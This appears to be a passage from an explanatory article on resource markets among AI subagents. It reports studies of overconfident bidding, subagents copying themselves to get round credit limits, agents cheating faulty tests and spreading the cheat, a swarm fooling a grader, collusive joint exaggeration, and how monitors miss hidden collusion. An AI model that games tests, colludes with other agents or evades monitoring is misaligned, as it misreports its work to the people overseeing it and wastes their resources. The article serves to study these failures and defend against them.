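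Gemini 3 Pro and GPT-5.2 both solved 80.6% of the tasks, but Gemini's average confidence was 93% and GPT-5.2's was 63%. In simulated auctions against a random price limit of up to $1, Gemini won 84.6% of the time and GPT-5.2 won 5.4%. Gemini expected to use about 1,800 tokens per task but used 56,000. Nobody had given either model a reason to exaggerate, yet the auction strongly favoured the overconfident one. Gemini also made the largest profit, so a system that kept the most profitable bidders would have selected for overconfidence.

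Telling the models about their past results improved their forecasts but not their profits. The models date from late 2025, and newer ones may judge their own abilities more accurately. Until they do, an orchestrator should correct bids using measured results, as Agora does, before using those bids to allocate resources.

### Rich bidders and thin markets

Credits that last from one task to the next give subagents something new to hoard. They also let a rich subagent outbid one that would make better use of the resource. For example, a subagent with 100 credits and a use worth 5 can outbid a rival with 4 credits and a use worth 50. Economy of Minds avoids the outbidding problem by fixing the bids, so wealth affects only whether a subagent survives and is copied.

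Resetting balances after each task prevents accumulation but brings back the year-end rush, because subagents lose nothing by spending credits that are about to expire. Letting balances shrink gradually is a compromise. If a subagent earns 10 credits per round and loses 10% of its balance, it can never hold more than 100, but it can still save for a difficult task. A spending cap also limits subagents with large balances, but a low cap hides urgent needs, since every subagent that reaches it makes the same bid. The studies described here don't test resets or caps, so how either would affect language models is uncertain.

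A subagent can get around any limit on balances by copying itself. If each new copy gets its own account with 50 credits, a subagent that has 50 credits and starts four copies controls 250. *Beyond Named Mechanisms* (Gurney and Morstatter, 2026) describes two ways to prevent this. A copy could work without an account, or it could take over the original's obligations but not its balance.

Small teams have a different problem, because with only one or two bidders for each resource, there is little competition. Gemp and colleagues reject adding identical copies of bidders, since the copies would bid away all the profit, leaving their owners no reason to take part. That argument applies to independent companies, but a developer's own subagents can't refuse to take part, so the developer can add copies, although running them costs money. The orchestrator could also set a minimum price based on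 past use, so that a lone bidder couldn't get a resource for almost nothing.

### When the market creates the self-interest

The most serious objection is that a market can create the behaviour it is meant to control. A frozen subagent with no stake in its allocation may waste tokens, but it has no reward to gain by hoarding them. Training it on profit gives it such a reward, and because profit is an individual reward, it brings the problems described earlier.

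Gemp and colleagues' design limits this danger because only the small bidding networks learn from profit. These networks can shade a bid, but they can't write a persuasive report or hide a file. Gemp and colleagues suggest that future work could also train the language models on profit, which would remove that protection.

A team reward is a more general solution. If all subagents share the value of the final result, moving credits between them doesn't change what any of them earns, and bids serve only to share information. Xu and colleagues use a team reward for the bids but not for the actions. A team reward also makes the price less necessary, since a subagent that understood the whole task would take only what it could use better than the others. In practice, each subagent sees only its own part of the task, and a price can indicate how much the others need the same resource.

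An orchestrator that can estimate its subagents' needs on its own, as in Hamri and Talgam-Cohen's method, doesn't need a market. An internal market is useful mainly when subagents know a lot about their own work that the orchestrator can't measure or predict.

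## Imitation and collusion among subagents

The scoring rules, charges and prices described so far each give a subagent a reason to be honest, whatever other subagents report. But subagents that see each other's work can pick up each other's habits, and two that exaggerate together can both gain even when either would lose by exaggerating alone.

### One accepted cheat

Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 preregistered experiments with about 20,000 agents based on six commercial models. Each agent got a programming problem with a faulty test, so correct code always failed. Vaid told agents not to write special code for the test inputs, and to stop and explain if they couldn't complete the task. Agents cheated by writing code that returned the wrong answer the test expected.

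When agents worked alone, 7% cheated. In teams, each agent could open a file showing the code its teammates had submitted in the previous round and whether the system had accepted it. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the difference between working alone and in a team came from the instructions. In the first round, when the file was still empty, 33% of team members cheated. Vaid traced this to a statement in the instructions that the system accepts code that passes the visible tests. A later experiment, which varied the number of accepted cheats in the file, is therefore a better measure of imitation.

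| Model | No accepted cheat | One accepted cheat | Three accepted cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never copied the cheat. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see one.

These agents had no rivals and anyone could read their code, so they weren't misreporting to win resources. But an orchestrator that allocates by tests passed would reward this cheat as readily as a false claim of success, and rerunning the tests wouldn't expose the cheat. The experiments also suggest that a subagent that is honest when tested alone may behave differently in a team.

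Vaid then built 12 networks of 256 agents, in which each agent saw the unlabelled code of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round. On one problem, the share of cheaters among the other agents rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds when honest agents stayed silent. Agents with a cheating neighbour cheated 44% of the time, and the rest cheated 2% of the time. On a second problem, none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task. Fourteen of the 17 experiments, including this one, used only GPT-5.6 Luna.

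Cheating has also spread among agents in less controlled settings. The technology site tbreak describes a swarm of 100 agents that had genuinely solved 37 problems when one agent found a way to fool the automatic grader. The trick spread through a shared library, and the swarm got the other 34 problems marked as solved in 27 minutes. About 24% of the agents objected but could not stop it.

The cause is harder to identify in such cases. The Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* discusses OpenAI agents that shared exploits on a message board, and points out that agents probably found the board only if they were already looking for ways to cheat. Vaid's experiments mostly avoid this problem because the researcher decided what each agent saw.

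### Two exaggerations that pay together

A pivot charge makes honesty a subagent's best policy if the others' claims are fixed, but it doesn't stop two subagents from changing their claims together. Ausubel and Milgrom show this in *The Lovely but Lonely Vickrey Auction* with an auction of two radio licences, an example that is easy to adapt to subagents.

Suppose the orchestrator has two blocks of tokens. Subagent C has a task worth 20 that needs both blocks. Subagents A and B can each use one block for work worth 5. The orchestrator chooses the allocation with the highest total claimed value, and C always claims 20.

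| A claims | B claims | Who gets the blocks | A's gain after the charge | B's gain after the charge | True total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | C | 0 | 0 | 20 |
| 20 | 5 | A and B | −10 | 5 | 10 |
| 20 | 20 | A and B | 5 | 5 | 10 |

If only A exaggerates, C loses the blocks. The others could have produced 20 without A but produce only 5 with it, so A pays 15 for a block worth 5. If B also claims 20, the others appear to produce 20 with or without A, so A pays nothing. The same is true of B, and the principal loses half the value.

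This deal would be fragile between independent subagents. If B claims 20, A gets its free block even if it honestly claims 5, and B is then charged 15. Under Zhou and colleagues' Audited Pivot Scoring, A would do better to claim honestly, because the rule also penalizes inaccurate confidence. But two copies of one model with similar instructions will often make the same choice, so they are more likely to both be honest or both exaggerate. If they tend to exaggerate on the same tasks during training, the charge could even reinforce the habit.

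The trick works because C needs both blocks. If C could produce 10 with a single block, A and B would each pay 10 for a block worth 5, and their joint exaggeration would fail. The danger is therefore greatest when a subagent needs several resources together, such as a tool and enough context space to use its output. A single subagent could also use the trick alone by entering under two names, so an orchestrator shouldn't treat a subagent's own helpers as separate claimants.

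In the auctions studied in *Collusion-proof Auction Design using Side Information* (2025), colluders never win more items than they would by bidding honestly, and only large coalitions do serious harm. That result can't apply to the example with C, because colluding there wins A and B two blocks instead of none. *Designing Coalition-Proof Reverse Auctions over Continuous Goods* (2017) notes that no mechanism can stop all bidders from inflating their prices at once. It focuses on preventing collusion among bidders that would lose if they bid honestly, as A and B would.

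### Coordination without messages

Subagents may be able to coordinate without communicating. *Tacit Coordination of Large Language Models* (Aharon, La Malfa and colleagues, 2026) tested more than 20 models on games in which two players score only if they independently choose the same option. One game offered five times of the week, and people usually chose Saturday night.

Aharon and colleagues measured how often choices matched, on a scale where random choice scores about 1. On the questions from Nottingham, people who were trying to match scored 2.18. Llama models scored 2.50 with each other, and Qwen models scored 2.14. People clearly did better than a group that mixed several model families. The researchers found that models from one family coordinate better because their answers vary less.

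More reasoning didn't improve coordination. Models often chose the first option on the list, sometimes explaining that another model would probably do the same. This suggests that copies can coordinate through shared habits, without a plan. In the example with C, A and B wouldn't need to make the same claim, since both gain whenever each claims more than 15.

However, matching in these games harmed nobody, and the instructions offered a reward for it. The results show that models can coordinate silently, but not that subagents would do so against an orchestrator, and copies that share the principal's aims would have no reason to.

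### Measuring collusion in words and actions

*COLOSSEUM* (Nakamura, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that can talk. The agents work on cooperative tasks with a known objective, such as dividing software tickets among engineers, scheduling meetings, or moving patients and supplies between hospitals. The framework measures the loss from a coalition as regret, which is the best cooperative result minus the team's actual result.

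A second measure, coalition advantage, shows whether the loss falls more on coalition members or on the other agents. It is the other agents' average regret minus the members' average regret, where an agent's own regret is how much more it could have earned by changing only its own choice. If regret averages 4 for the other agents and 1 for members, the coalition's advantage is 3. A separate model also reads the messages and rates them for collusion from 0 to 5. Together, the two kinds of evidence distinguish three cases.

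| Type of collusion | Collusive messages | Collusive actions |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | Yes | Yes |
| Attempted | Yes | No |
| Hidden | No | Yes |

The researchers gave two randomly chosen agents a private channel, without suggesting that they collude, and compared the results with runs that had no private channel. Across 19 models, the average collusion rating of the messages rose by 0.51 points (95% confidence interval 0.35 to 0.71). Coalition advantage rose by 0.31, but the interval ran from −0.52 to 1.19, so the channel may not have affected the agents' actions.

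The change in messages may also be harmless. In one example of unprompted "collusion", an agent told its partner which task it was taking so they wouldn't duplicate work. Nakamura and colleagues also acknowledge that they can't separate the effect of secrecy from the effect of having more room to talk.

In a larger test of GPT-4.1 mini, coalition advantage rose by 2.18 (95% confidence interval 0.07 to 4.30). But the researchers chose that model because it had shown a large effect in the first test, so the evidence is tentative. When they told the two agents to maximize their joint reward, coalition advantage rose in 15 of the 19 models, compared with 11 without that instruction. A private channel seems more dangerous when the agents already have a reason to favour each other.

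### Rejecting a cheat isn't enough

Subagents may copy a cheat even after the orchestrator has caught and rejected it. Most of Vaid's agents copied a cheat that the shared file labelled as rejected. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw these cheats also cheated. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance of a cheat and penalized the cheater reduced copying only from 96% to 68%.

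One reason may be that the file still shows how to pass the faulty test. The orchestrator could remove rejected code from the file, although Vaid didn't test this. It would be better to run hidden tests before labelling any work as accepted, to avoid accepting the cheat at all. These tests are useful only if their expected answers are right.

Early warnings also helped. When the cheat had no label, 20% of agents cheated after a teammate warned them about the faulty test and the rule. When the system had already accepted the cheat, 82% still cheated after the same warning. In another test with an unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated without a warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two warnings. An orchestrator could therefore let subagents report a faulty test immediately and pass the warning on before it accepts any work.

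Replacing a subagent after it cheats can also help. Vaid gave a second problem with an empty file either to the same agent in the same conversation or to a new agent that received only the first agent's notes.

| How the second problem began | Cheated after an accepted cheat on the first problem | Cheated after an empty file on the first problem |
|---|---|---|
| Same conversation | 70% | 32% |
| New agent with notes | 39% | 32% |

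The reset removed most of the extra cheating, but about a third of agents cheated even when they hadn't seen earlier cheating. A reset can remove what a subagent learned from its conversation, but not a tendency in its weights or a bad incentive in its instructions.

### Mixing models and watching channels

Aharon and colleagues found that models from the same family match each other's choices more often, so using different models in different roles should make silent coordination harder. But a shared cue can undo some of this protection. When the researchers told models to choose as somebody from a particular city would, mixed groups matched at least as well as people. Mixing models can also make useful coordination harder.

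Including a model that resists copying, as Claude Opus 5.5 did, may help against imitation, especially if it warns the others. However, Vaid cites another study in which Claude Opus 4.7 copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5, so developers should test the particular model and task. Most teams in Nakamura and colleagues' experiments used a single model, so the results provide little evidence on whether mixing models prevents collusion.

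The evidence that monitoring private channels helps is more direct. Nakamura and colleagues told pairs of GPT-5.4 mini agents to collude and had a separate monitor, running on the same model, read their private messages and post any coordination it found to the public board. Over 40 paired runs, monitoring cut the average coalition advantage from 3.8 to 0.4. The confidence interval for the reduction was wide, from 0.7 to 6.1, and the monitor knew which channel to read.

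Removing unnecessary private channels would be simpler, but public channels can also spread a cheat, as Vaid's shared file did. A developer could keep a channel for coordination and remove unverified solutions from it. Limits on channels would not stop copies of the same model from coordinating through shared habits.

Messages alone also don't reliably indicate harm. Across the 19 models, Nakamura and colleagues found no significant relationship between collusive messages and coalition advantage. A monitor that reads only messages would miss hidden collusion, and treating every private agreement as harmful would interrupt ordinary teamwork. Similarly, a count of deals in the Hierarchical Game would include many that the agents never carried out.

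An orchestrator can also check facts independently. When colluding agents spread a false claim that a colleague was unavailable, 8 of 40 agents believed it. None did when everyone could see a reliable record of the colleague's availability. This check requires a trusted record, which an orchestrator may have for a calendar or token balance but not for a prediction of a task's difficulty.

Regret is also hard to calculate outside such experiments, because the orchestrator rarely knows the best possible result. It could instead run a sample of tasks with and without a private channel and compare the results. To look for joint exaggeration, it could compare a group's claims with its later results on tasks where the group won resources. Both comparisons would miss a habit that copies show in every run if the measure of success rewards it, so the orchestrator would also need an independent check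 of the work, such as hidden tests.
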